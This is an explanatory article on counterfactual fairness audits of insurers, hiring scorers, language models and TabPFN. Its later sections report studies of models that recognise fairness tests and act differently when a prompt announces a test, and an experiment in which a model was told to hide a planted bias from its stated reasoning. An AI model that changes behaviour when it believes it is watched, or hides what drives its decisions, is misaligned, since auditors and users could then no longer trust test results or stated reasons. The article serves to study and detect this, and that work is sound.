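To check whether the comparison website had caused these differences, Fabris and colleagues collected 288 quotes directly from one insurer's website in December 2020, all for 32-year-olds with good claims records. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos paid a median of €213 more than otherwise identical drivers born in Milan, while 96 percent of repeated queries agreed to within €5. In the most extreme 5 percent of pairs, the gap was at least €1,116, but each birthplace had only 48 pairs, so that figure is based on two or three of them. The average Italian premium in early 2026 was €423, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Car insurance, average price at €423*.

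Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, far too few for an insurer to estimate their accident risk. On the insurer's website, Laos and Ghana had identical summary figures in all cases, which suggests that the insurer put both countries in one category.

One company had earlier told Italy's anti-discrimination office, UNAR, that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got their licence. That can't explain the gap on this website, because the site asked for the year of arrival in Italy, and the invented drivers had arrived two years before getting their licences.

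AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* repeated the test, named four companies and reported other explanations from insurers. Mps, one of the four, replied that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and on quieter roads. This doesn't fit the market-wide results. If that were the reason, drivers born in Milan and Naples would each be cheaper to insure in the other city, so the effect should roughly cancel out over the three cities. Drivers born in Ghana live away from their birthplace wherever they live in Italy, so they should, if anything, pay less than drivers born in Milan.

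Another insurer, Genertel, denied using birthplace and said that invented drivers are missing from its databases, which can change the price. The researchers answered that, if so, Genertel would be giving invalid quotes to drivers missing from its database. AlgorithmWatch points out that the supervisor also uses invented profiles. The objection is also weaker for a paired test because both drivers are invented, so a missing record would explain the gap only if it affected the price more for one birthplace than for another.

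Using real people can make this problem worse. The Italian charity COSPE submitted the real details of two Italian researchers, then changed one item at a time. The original details may match a record in the insurer's database but the edited ones may not, so the two requests can differ in more than the edited field.

### Quotes that never appear

Comparing the prices each company quotes to two drivers leaves out any company that quotes only one of them. Suppose insurer X charges €400 and insurer Y charges €700 regardless of the driver, but X doesn't give the second driver a quote. The comparison shows no difference, even though the second driver's cheapest offer is €300 higher.

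In the 2020 audit, 18-year-olds got 7.1 quotes on average and 32-year-olds got 9.8. One company never quoted for 18-year-olds and always did for the older drivers. Another never quoted for drivers in the worst claims class, and a third always quoted for residents of Rome and Milan but only 26 percent of the time for residents of Naples. Fabris and colleagues also paired 18-year-olds with otherwise identical 32-year-olds. In 26 percent of pairs, the company that gave the older driver the cheapest quote did not appear in the younger driver's results.

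IVASS had noticed signs of this in 2014, when it tried seven profiles on six comparison websites. Some of the websites blamed timeouts, which do occur. In the 2020 audit, 17 percent of repeated queries returned one quote more or fewer than the original. But random timeouts would not remove a company from the results of every 18-year-old and no one else. Italian law requires insurers to offer this cover to every driver, though a company missing from one website may still sell to the driver elsewhere.

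Missing quotes also explain part of the gender result. In the 5 percent of pairs where the cheapest quote most favoured the man, the company that gave him that quote did not appear on the woman's page 84 percent of the time. An auditor who saw only the prices might have attributed these gaps to the insurers' pricing models.

### The same test in 2024

In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 profiles. They added marital status, education and profession, and replaced Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, whose citizens form Italy's largest African and Asian communities. The website blocked automated queries, so they entered some by hand. The table again uses the average of the five cheapest quotes.

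| Pair | Median difference | Middle 90% of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome vs Milan | €2 | €0 to €9 |
| Born in Naples vs Milan | €113 | −€199 to €382 |
| Born in Morocco vs Milan | €252 | −€178 to €1,187 |
| Born in China vs Milan | €128 | −€75 to €712 |
| Living in Naples vs Milan | €278 | −€346 to €1,954 |
| No qualifications vs master's degree | €99 | −€7 to €896 |
| Woman vs man | €0 | −€61 to €128 |
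| Identical drivers | €0 | €0 to €0 |

Drivers born in Naples or abroad were still at a disadvantage, and the effect of gender still had no consistent direction. The median for Naples was about twice the 2020 figure, but this doesn't show that the effect grew, because the two audits used different ages, claims classes and companies.

Among the identical pairs, 98 percent agreed to within €5, but the average difference was €10. The other 2 percent must therefore have differed by hundreds of euros on average. An extreme gap in a single pair is weak evidence until the tester has repeated both queries.

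The results on missing quotes were less clear. One company quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco, and another showed the earlier imbalance between Naples and Milan. But two companies quoted only or almost only for drivers in the worst claims class, the opposite of the pattern in 2020. Rondina and colleagues did not test 18-year-olds, who had received the fewest quotes.

They suggest education may be a proxy for age. Their test can't confirm or rule this out, because both drivers in each pair were the same age. It shows that prices change with education when age is fixed, which could happen if a model had split the weight between the two inputs, as model C does with latitude and temperature.

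They also note that Milan had more road accidents than Naples and a higher death rate per inhabitant, although Naples residents pay more. Neither figure measures the cost of claims per insured car, so neither shows that the price gap is unjustified. The gap is still disputed. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Car insurance* reports talks between the government, IVASS and insurers about premiums in the south, including proposals to change how location affects prices.

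### Names and places in Ireland

In *Pricing risk*, Byrne collected nearly 40,000 quotes from ten Irish insurers, using names associated with different genders and ethnic groups and addresses in 20 places. Quotes for men and women did not differ. Names made no significant difference within the same place either, but average quotes were higher in places where more residents belonged to ethnic minorities. An auditor who changed only the names would have missed this difference between places.

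Places with more crime, deprivation and fatal accidents also had higher quotes. The study covered 20 places and several of these characteristics overlap, so it can't show which characteristics the insurers use, if any. It does show that the effect of one field depended on another, since a claim, penalty points or the lack of a no-claims bonus raised quotes more in places where quotes were already high.

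Byrne's statistical model controlled for the hour, day and month of each quote. But the profiles tied driving experience to age, so that a 40-year-old always had 22 years of experience, and the audit therefore can't separate the effects of the two.

### Two queries per hiring decision

The insurance audits look for patterns across many invented drivers. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, instead checks each real decision. The auditor lists the inputs that should not affect the result, such as sex, race and being over 40. If s is the system's score, x the candidate and x′ the same candidate with all the listed inputs set to a fixed baseline, the shift is

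Δ = s(x) − s(x′).

The method flags the candidate if x and x′ fall on different sides of the pass mark. This takes two queries per decision and doesn't require access to the system's code.

A flag is sound for the deployed scorer because the second query shows that changing the listed inputs changes the decision. This assumes the scorer always gives the same answer to the same input. If it doesn't, the auditor has to repeat both queries before trusting a flag.

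Without access to a commercial hiring system, Barach tested logistic regressions trained on public data. One predicted which people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for passing a job screening. The method flagged 8.0 percent of 14,653 decisions, but only 0.90 percent of all decisions were rejections that became passes. The other 7.1 percent were passes that became rejections, and they made up more than half of all passes.

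These reversals are surprising because the baseline was supposed to represent the favoured group. For at least one listed input, the baseline value must have scored lower than the candidate's real value. That input is most likely age, because people over 40 often earn more than younger people. The number of candidates who appear to have been harmed therefore depends on the baseline.

Barach reports that reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55 percent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 percent for a review based on group membership. But the two queries already identify every harmed candidate, so a reviewer could review only those 0.90 percent.

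The method also produces an explanation for each flag, using a linear approximation of the scorer. One rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 when the auditor neutralised the listed inputs. The explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5 points, or a little over half of the increase. The flag is more reliable than the explanation because it comes from the scorer itself rather than the approximation.

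The test misses proxies that are not on the auditor's list. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, show how closely one field in the same census data matches sex: the "husband" category contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. Barach's scorer did not receive this field. If it had, and the auditor had not listed it, the second query would have changed a married woman's sex to male but left this field as "wife".

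Even when Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's pass rate rose only from 8 to 45 percent of men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 80 percent indicates adverse impact. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which are correlated with the protected attributes. These may carry some legitimate information about candidates, so the gap alone doesn't show how many unlisted proxies the scorer uses.

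### What a changed answer proves in law

Courts and regulators have accepted paired quotes as grounds for further investigation, and lawyers have based lawsuits on them. Cronache di ordinario razzismo, an Italian website that documents racism, describes a lawsuit in Milan that cited quotes of €414 for Italians and €625 for drivers from Cameroon.

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and companies can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage, which is lawful if the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues build on Tschantz's distinction between capacity and proxy use, and argue that using a proxy can count as direct discrimination if it meets a legal standard for each:

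- **Capacity:** the proxy has an "inextricable" link to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy has to sex. A strong correlation is probably not enough.
- **Use:** the proxy had a significant influence on the person's worse treatment, although it need not have been the main cause.

A what-if test provides evidence only of use. To establish capacity, a claimant needs data on who has the proxy and an explanation of its link to the protected trait. In one British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay, so the link to sex was exact.

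The Italian audits are strong evidence that car insurance prices depend on birthplace. A claim of direct ethnic discrimination could still fail, because the EU's highest court held in *Jyske Finans* that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

Italy's authorities avoid this problem by objecting to the use of birthplace itself. In 2012, UNAR recommended that insurers charge Italians and foreigners the same, all else being equal. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, IVASS wrote to insurers in 2014 that higher prices for people born in certain countries were highly discriminatory, and asked them to stop taking country of birth into account. An outside test can provide direct evidence of whether insurers have done so. But the letter is not binding, and its wording does not obviously cover price differences between people born in Naples and people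 born in Milan.

Binding EU law bans insurers from using gender to set premiums, but it allows prices to depend on engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars. The audits fit this rule well because they change gender and hold the car fixed. They show that gender affected what drivers saw. But where the difference came from a missing quote, they don't show that any insurer used gender to set a price.

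### The same model on different hardware

A company can also change individual decisions without retraining or editing its model, because different chips and software round numbers differently as they calculate. In *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026), a small language model made 204,204 decisions on public records about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. The researchers varied how the computer did the arithmetic and kept the weights, records and pass marks fixed.

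Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as a more precise 64-bit reference on three types of graphics processor. A faster setting, which rounds some numbers before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another. The reported overlap implies that only about 22 decisions changed on both. All the changed decisions were close to the pass mark.

FP8, a common way to reduce the cost of running models, changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8 percent. It also rounds the model's weights and uses different software, so arithmetic alone may not explain the difference. The 1.8 percent is twice the 0.90 percent of decisions that Barach counted as harmed, though the models and data were different.

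Group results were more stable, and none of these changes altered whether a model met the four-fifths rule. But under FP8, a larger model selected 54 percent of people instead of 45 percent, and its gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the 5-point limit that Zhang and Chu had set. The original gap was close enough to the limit that a different sample of people could also have brought it below 5 points.

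Repeated runs on the same set-up almost always gave the same decisions. An outside tester could therefore send one query ten times in an afternoon, get the same answer each time, and then get a different one after the company moved to new hardware. Zhang and Chu note that auditors can't currently verify the arithmetic behind a hosted model.

### A protocol for outside tests

1. **Decide what counts as a result.** Before the first query, write down the edits, the expected response and the smallest difference that matters. Count a missing quote or an error message as an outcome.
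2. **Interleave the queries.** For two drivers, use an order such as Milan, Ghana, Ghana, Milan. If prices rise by €1 with each query, both drivers' averages rise by €1.50 and the drift cancels out. Reverse the order in a random half of the blocks.
3. **Repeat unchanged queries throughout.** Include them in every block and again on later days, since a system can be steady for an hour and change overnight. Repeat both halves of any extreme pair.
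4. **Add a placebo change.** For example, change the email address. A website may return a saved copy of its answer to an identical query, which would hide the noise, but an edited query is more likely to run afresh.
5. **Change something that must matter.** Moving a driver from the best claims class to the worst should raise the price. If it doesn't, the edits may not be reaching the model.
6. **Save the whole exchange.** Keep the completed form, every company and price returned, the date and time, and whether a person or a program entered the data. Check that the website has not overwritten the edited field.
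7. **Try another route.** Run some of the same pairs on the company's own website to find out whether an intermediary causes the difference.
8. **List what could not be held fixed.** This usually includes outside records, area statistics, A/B tests, the model's version and the hardware. For each one, say whether it could affect the two halves of a pair differently.

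## Testing language models and TabPFN on records about people

Instead of training a model, the energy supplier could paste the records of 80 past houses into a prompt, add the record of another house, and ask a language model to predict that house's demand. A tester could still change the temperature in that house's record, run the prompt again and compare the answers.

A model fitted to one table treats latitude as a column of numbers, so renaming the column doesn't change its predictions. A language model has already learned from text about latitude, cold and heating. Its answer can depend on the column's name, the wording of the question, the order of the houses and the examples in the prompt. The fixed function f is therefore the model plus its prompt and settings, and a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

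### Patients whose true risk is known

Wu and Xiao measured how much four language models relied on proxies and how much reliance the data justified. In August 2026 they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each prompt described two simulated patients and asked which one to treat first.

The simulation assigns every patient to one of two hidden groups, which stand for a protected attribute such as race. The prompt never mentions the group. In the main version, each patient has twelve fields. Eight are clinical, always affect the patient's true risk, and do not depend on the group. The other four are proxies, which tend to be higher in group 1 than in group 0. The researchers choose how much the proxies add to the true risk.

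For each of 99 pairs, they took the patient with the higher true risk and calculated what that patient's proxies would be in each group. They kept the clinical fields and the other patient fixed. They also showed every version in both orders, because some models favour the patient listed first or second. Reliance is the average over pairs of

(share of choices for the patient with group 1 proxies) − (share with group 0 proxies).

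If a model picks the patient in both orders with the group 1 proxies but in only one order with the group 0 proxies, that pair contributes 1 − 0.5, or 50 percentage points. Changing all four proxies together prevents one from masking the effect of another.

### Reliance on fields that predicted nothing

Wu and Xiao first gave the proxies no effect on risk. In the test without examples, the prompt said that higher values meant greater severity, so a model that used the proxies was following instructions. In a stricter test, they removed that sentence and gave the models 80 example patients with their risk scores. Switching the proxies moved Sonnet's choices by 21 points, DeepSeek's by 24, Qwen's by 25 and GPT's by 29. It moved the choices of both references, the true rule and a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 patients, by 0 points.

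The models also ranked 30 to 38 percent of the original pairs wrongly, compared with 2 percent for the regression. Their reliance on the proxies may be part of a general failure to identify which fields matter. Adding a useless field with no link to the group would help to test this. If the models relied on it as much as on the proxies, the problem would not be specific to proxies. The models would still treat people in the two groups differently, whatever the cause.

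DeepSeek's result also depends heavily on pairs where the model's choice changed with the order of the patients. Counting only pairs where it chose the same patient in both orders reduces the effect from 24 points to 3. These pairs are a selected set, probably the easier ones, so the smaller figure doesn't replace the larger one. But it suggests that the proxies mattered mainly when DeepSeek didn't strongly favor either patient.

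In a separate check on Sonnet with six fields, the prompt stated the scoring rule and its weights, and the proxy effect was exactly zero. Sonnet could therefore apply a stated rule, although the models had trouble inferring the rule themselves.

### What happened as the proxies became informative

Wu and Xiao then increased the proxies' contribution to true risk in steps, until they accounted for about a third of its variance. The table shows reliance in percentage points for tests with 80 examples and neutral names for the proxies.

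| | No information | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The regression adjusted to the evidence, but the language models hardly did. To summarise this, Wu and Xiao fitted a line for each model:

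model's reliance = α + γ × regression's reliance.

A slope γ of 1 means the model adjusts as much as the regression, and 0 means it doesn't adjust at all. The slope pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. A first set of GPT answers gave similar slopes, but averaging two new runs in October gave 0.28, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.53. GPT may adjust somewhat, though much less than the regression.

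In the strongest condition, Sonnet's 24 points and DeepSeek's 21 are close to the regression's 23. A tester who ran only that condition would conclude that both models gave the proxies about the right weight. But both models gave the proxies nearly the same weight when the proxies were uninformative, so the agreement was a coincidence. Testing at several levels of evidence exposes this, just as testing several sizes of edit exposed model D.

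Accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Sonnet ranked 27 and 26 percent of pairs wrongly in two six-field tests that differed only in the examples supplied, but its reliance was 10 points in one test and −8 in the other.

### Numbers, levels and codes

One reason for the excess reliance may be that models treat any rising scale as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four equal-sized bands. One version of the prompt labelled the bands level 1 to level 4, and the other used two-letter codes that were not in alphabetical order. Both versions gave the same information, and the proxies again predicted nothing.

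| Model | Levels | Codes | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Levels produced more reliance than codes in all four models, although DeepSeek's interval includes zero. GPT's figures are averages of two runs. In the first run, codes produced slightly more reliance than levels, so a tester with only that run would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

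The order of the labels explains only part of the effect. Sonnet's reliance was 21 points with the original numbers, so replacing them with levels reduced it more than replacing levels with codes did. Switching from numbers to levels also removes detail, since everyone in a band gets the same label.

A tester can easily repeat this check on a real prompt. Wu and Xiao suggest starting with ordered fields that track group membership, such as deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers. If the order carries information, however, the tester should expect reliance to fall somewhat after switching to codes.

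### How names and examples change the result

The names of the proxies mattered too. Wu and Xiao kept the numbers and replaced biomarker names, such as "oxidative stress ratio", with social ones, such as "neighborhood care access". Without examples in the prompt, the social names lowered reliance on the proxies by 21 points for Sonnet, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. Training may have made the models cautious about social information, but the new names also carry their own meanings. For example, a higher "community health index" suggests less need for care, although the prompt said that higher values were worse.

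Adding examples largely removed this difference for Sonnet. With social names, its reliance rose from −1 point without examples to 19 points with 80. If a hospital's prompt contained examples but an auditor's did not, the auditor would find almost no reliance.

When the proxies had social names, Sonnet relied on them even without support from the examples. Its reliance was still 16 points when Wu and Xiao chose 80 examples in which each proxy had exactly zero correlation with risk. With neutral names, raising that correlation from 0 to 0.4 increased Sonnet's reliance by 12 points and the regression's by only 2. The regression changed less because it accounts for the clinical fields, which left the proxies little to explain, while Sonnet responded more to the raw correlation.

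A model's answers to the same prompt can change over time. Sonnet gave the same answers to 98 percent of prompts repeated within October, but only 80 percent of its October answers matched those from August. The cause is unknown. The software that sent the requests also added a hidden system message, which was the same for every version of a patient's record but may have affected how Sonnet read the fields. A test report should therefore give the date and full set-up as well as the model's name.

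### Hospital records and a positive control

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on records of diabetes patients from US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. The model had to decide which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The proxies were two unordered categories, the patient's insurer and the source of the admission. The outcome rule gave them no weight. For each edit, the researchers replaced the recorded categories with ones typical of a similar patient of the other race, Black or white.

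The average effect across 1,200 pairs was 0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 1.3 points for the regression. This fits the idea that unordered categories cause less trouble, but the edits were also mild. Only 379 of the edited patients had any category changed, and very few moved into or out of the insurance category that includes Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

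The researchers ran a positive control to test whether Sonnet would use the insurer at all. They gave Medicaid a weight in the outcome rule and changed every edited patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid. This rule implied a shift of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3, so the near-zero result doesn't mean that Sonnet ignores insurers. Repeating the Medicaid swap under the original rule would show whether Sonnet also reacts strongly when the insurer predicts nothing.

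### Influences missing from the stated reasoning

Wu and Xiao's study and the hiring audit that neutralised a list of inputs both tested proxies chosen in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use language models to propose which influences to test. They also check whether the tested model mentions each influence when it explains its decision.

1. **Propose.** The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and shows three from each to a language model, which suggests concepts that might affect a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
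2. **Edit.** A language model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the concept and one that removes or weakens it. Another model rejects concepts whose edits change too much else. It rejected 42 percent.
3. **Compare.** The tested model decides on both versions. The program counts the applications accepted only with the concept and those accepted only without it, and tests whether the two counts differ by more than chance, correcting for the number of concepts.
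4. **Read the reasoning.** A language model checks whether the tested model cited the concept as a reason. An influence counts as unstated if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 percent of the reversed decisions.

The program adds applications in stages and stops early when a result is clear or has little chance of becoming significant. This saves about a third of the cost.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table lists the unstated influences in hiring and loans, with the size of each given as the difference in acceptance rates in percentage points.

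| Task | Favoured | Models | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black-associated names or affiliations | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5–2.8 |
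| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed one pair of loan applications with the same finances but different religious affiliations. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own. Across 2,500 applications, changing the religious affiliation produced about 92 more approvals in one direction than in the other, and the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the reversed decisions.

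An auditor could easily leave English proficiency and formal writing off their list, though either could act as a proxy for national origin or education. Whether a lender may consider them is a separate question. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, fair or unfair.

A model can be missing from a row even if the influence was present. Grok, for example, often discussed applicants' likely race or gender openly, so the program did not count those influences as unstated. The checking model could also wrongly count a mention as a reason, since Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background but called it irrelevant to the loan.

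The researchers also tested the program on planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour 20 concepts. When they told Gemma to hide the bias, the program found 85 percent of the cases and got the direction right each time. It correctly excluded every case in which Gemma stated the bias. But the program can't find an influence that nobody proposes, and its rewritten applications sometimes contain unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia.

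### Why reasoning can increase the number of reversals

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested how writing out reasoning before answering affects language models' paired decisions. They ran QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen3-32B, each with and without reasoning. The models predicted income in the US census data, reoffending among criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset, and missed credit card payments. The edit changed the person's sex or, for the defendants, race.

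A reversal is a pair in which the two versions get different answers. Across 41,404 pairs, reasoning removed 620 reversals and created 3,508. The share of reversals rose from 1.7 to 8.6 percent, with increases for every model on every dataset. Pan and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at ten points and asked for an answer each time. In pairs where reasoning created a reversal, the gap between the two versions' probabilities grew as the reasoning went on, from an average of 0.02 without reasoning to 0.84 at the end.

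Much of the imbalance between created and removed reversals would occur even if reasoning changed answers at random. Suppose 98 of 100 pairs start with matching answers, and reasoning has a 5 percent chance of changing each answer. The chance that exactly one answer in a pair changes is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent. That would create about 9.3 reversals among the 98 matching pairs and remove about 0.2 among the other two. A similar calculation by Pan and colleagues, based on their own data, predicts more created than removed reversals for every model and dataset.

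The models always output their most likely next word, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. But a one-word edit can change a long chain of reasoning even if the word has nothing to do with race or sex. Placebo edits of similar length would show how many reversals arise this way.

The direction of the reversals gives better evidence of bias. Overall, the split was fairly even: in the created reversals, the models answered "yes" only for the man or the White defendant in 1,638 cases and only for the woman or the non-White defendant in 1,870. Some individual results were less even. When QwQ-32B reasoned about defendants, it created 269 reversals in which it predicted reoffending only for the non-White version and 82 in which it predicted it only for the White version. For Qwen3-32B, the numbers were 174 and 170.

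An auditor who compares only average rates would miss most of these reversals. The gap between groups increased in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, decreased in four and stayed about the same in one. The auditor could therefore conclude that reasoning helps, even though many more individuals get an answer that depends on their sex or race.

### Models that identify the comparison as a test

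A language model can also respond to signs that someone is testing it. Four copies of a résumé with different names look like a fairness test, and a model may behave differently on them than in ordinary work.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi K3. The main requests described job applicants, credit files or emergency patients, using names associated with different races and genders. The models rated one case, made a yes-or-no decision on one, or ranked four. Combining four groups with these three subjects and three formats gave 36 planned comparisons, none of which remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

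When the four applications differed only in names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also ranked them equal every time when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. The prompt allowed ties, and the applications had the same merits, so a tie was the obvious answer. The ties don't establish that the models are fair, because they don't show how a name would affect a choice between applicants who differ in other ways.

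When asked to explain in their own words what these comparisons were for, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89 percent of the time. The rate was the same for applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Every transparent comparison had both identical content and a recognisable purpose, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The models' answers also depended on how they were asked about a comparison's purpose. When given a list of possible purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70 percent of disguised comparisons, but also for 74 percent of placebo comparisons, which had no difference in race or gender. When answering in their own words, they described only 2 and 5 percent of these, respectively, as fairness tests. Listing "fairness test" as an option apparently produced most of the recognition.

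### What a disguised design can detect

In the disguised comparisons, each request contained four applications of varying quality, and the models never ranked all four equal. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each list position. No single request contained a matched pair, but averaging over many requests balanced out quality and position, which left the effect of the names.

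In the placebo version, all four names were associated with the same race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to made-up groups. Any consistent difference between those groups would have been a false positive.

To find out how large an effect had to be for them to detect it, the researchers also added known differences to the rankings of emergency patients. When they added a difference of 0.50, they recovered 0.48, and when they added 0.25, they recovered 0.19. For added differences of 0.10 and 0.05, the intervals included zero. This checks the statistical analysis, since they added the differences to the rankings and not to a model.

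After an extension with 12,000 more ranked applications, the results ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black-associated names in hiring. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported a penalty of 0.067 positions, though for Asian applicants. The tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the published one.

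In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, switching between White- and Black-associated names changed the yes-or-no decision rate by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 2.7 to 5.1 points from similar edits. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models, asked for a single number, switched off reasoning where they could and had only 12 basic applications per subject. In an exploratory rerun of two models with reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black-associated names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a five-point scale. An average can shrink like this even if reasoning reverses more individual decisions.

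The study also shows that a faulty design can look like bias. In a check with reworded instructions, applications with Black-associated names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had paired those names with weaker applications. Comparing the same applications under different names reduced the gap to 0.01. Being listed first also moved an applicant up 0.11 positions on average.

Equal outputs are also limited evidence about how a model will respond to other prompts or how later versions will behave. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that Gemma-3-12B-IT treated mortgage applications with Black- and White-associated names alike. Its internal representations still differed by race, however, and amplifying that difference could reverse its decisions.

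### What happened when the prompt announced a test

Vohra and Ravikiran could not measure whether a model's answers change when it identifies a test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment, though not on records about people. They asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side to a bad cause.

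The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then stated in the first sentence of the prompt that it was a test of the model's behaviour. The bias fell for nearly every model they tried, almost disappearing for Claude Opus 4.7 and becoming slightly negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

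The announcement may have acted as a reminder to be careful, and it could affect loan or hiring decisions differently. That effect is still a good reason to make audit prompts resemble ordinary requests. A tester can also run the same cases with and without an announcement. If a proxy's effect shrinks when the prompt mentions a test, the result without the announcement is the better guide to ordinary use.

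A model's stated reasoning is not conclusive evidence of whether it has recognized a test. A judge found clear references to being tested in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts, but in only 2.6 percent of the summaries that users normally see.

### TabPFN and a planted shortcut

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, each generated by an artificial causal model. To predict new cases, it takes them as input together with labelled rows from the same table, without needing to change its weights. The labelled rows play the same role as the 80 patients in a language model's prompt, so a tester has to keep them fixed too.

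TabPFN might be less likely to use shortcuts because its training tables come from causal models. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested this by adding a proxy input. In the labelled rows, this input averaged 1 for positive cases, such as people with high incomes, and 0 for negative ones. In the edited test data, it averaged −1 for positive cases and still 0 for negative ones. A model that ignored the input would make the same predictions after the edit. The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

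| Dataset | TabPFN | Fine-tuned TabPFN | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87 | 89 | 70 | 56 | 51 |
| Bank customers | 97 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 93 |
| Law students | 27 | 27 | 62 | 28 | 25 |
| US census income | 82 | 82 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations. The heart data support this conclusion well, and the bank data support it slightly. On the census data, TabPFN did no better than the older methods. On the law data, it changed nearly three-quarters of its predictions, far more than the random forest did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the law data's extreme imbalance made the models more likely to rely on proxies.

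The design of the edit may explain much of the variation between datasets. The edit changes the average of the planted input only for positive cases, so few predictions will change in a dataset with few positive cases, even if the model relies heavily on that input. About three-quarters of the people in the census data have low incomes, so TabPFN's 75 percent accuracy after the edit is about what it would get by predicting a low income for everyone. The fact that 82 percent of its predictions didn't change is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Reporting the positive cases separately would make the datasets easier to compare.

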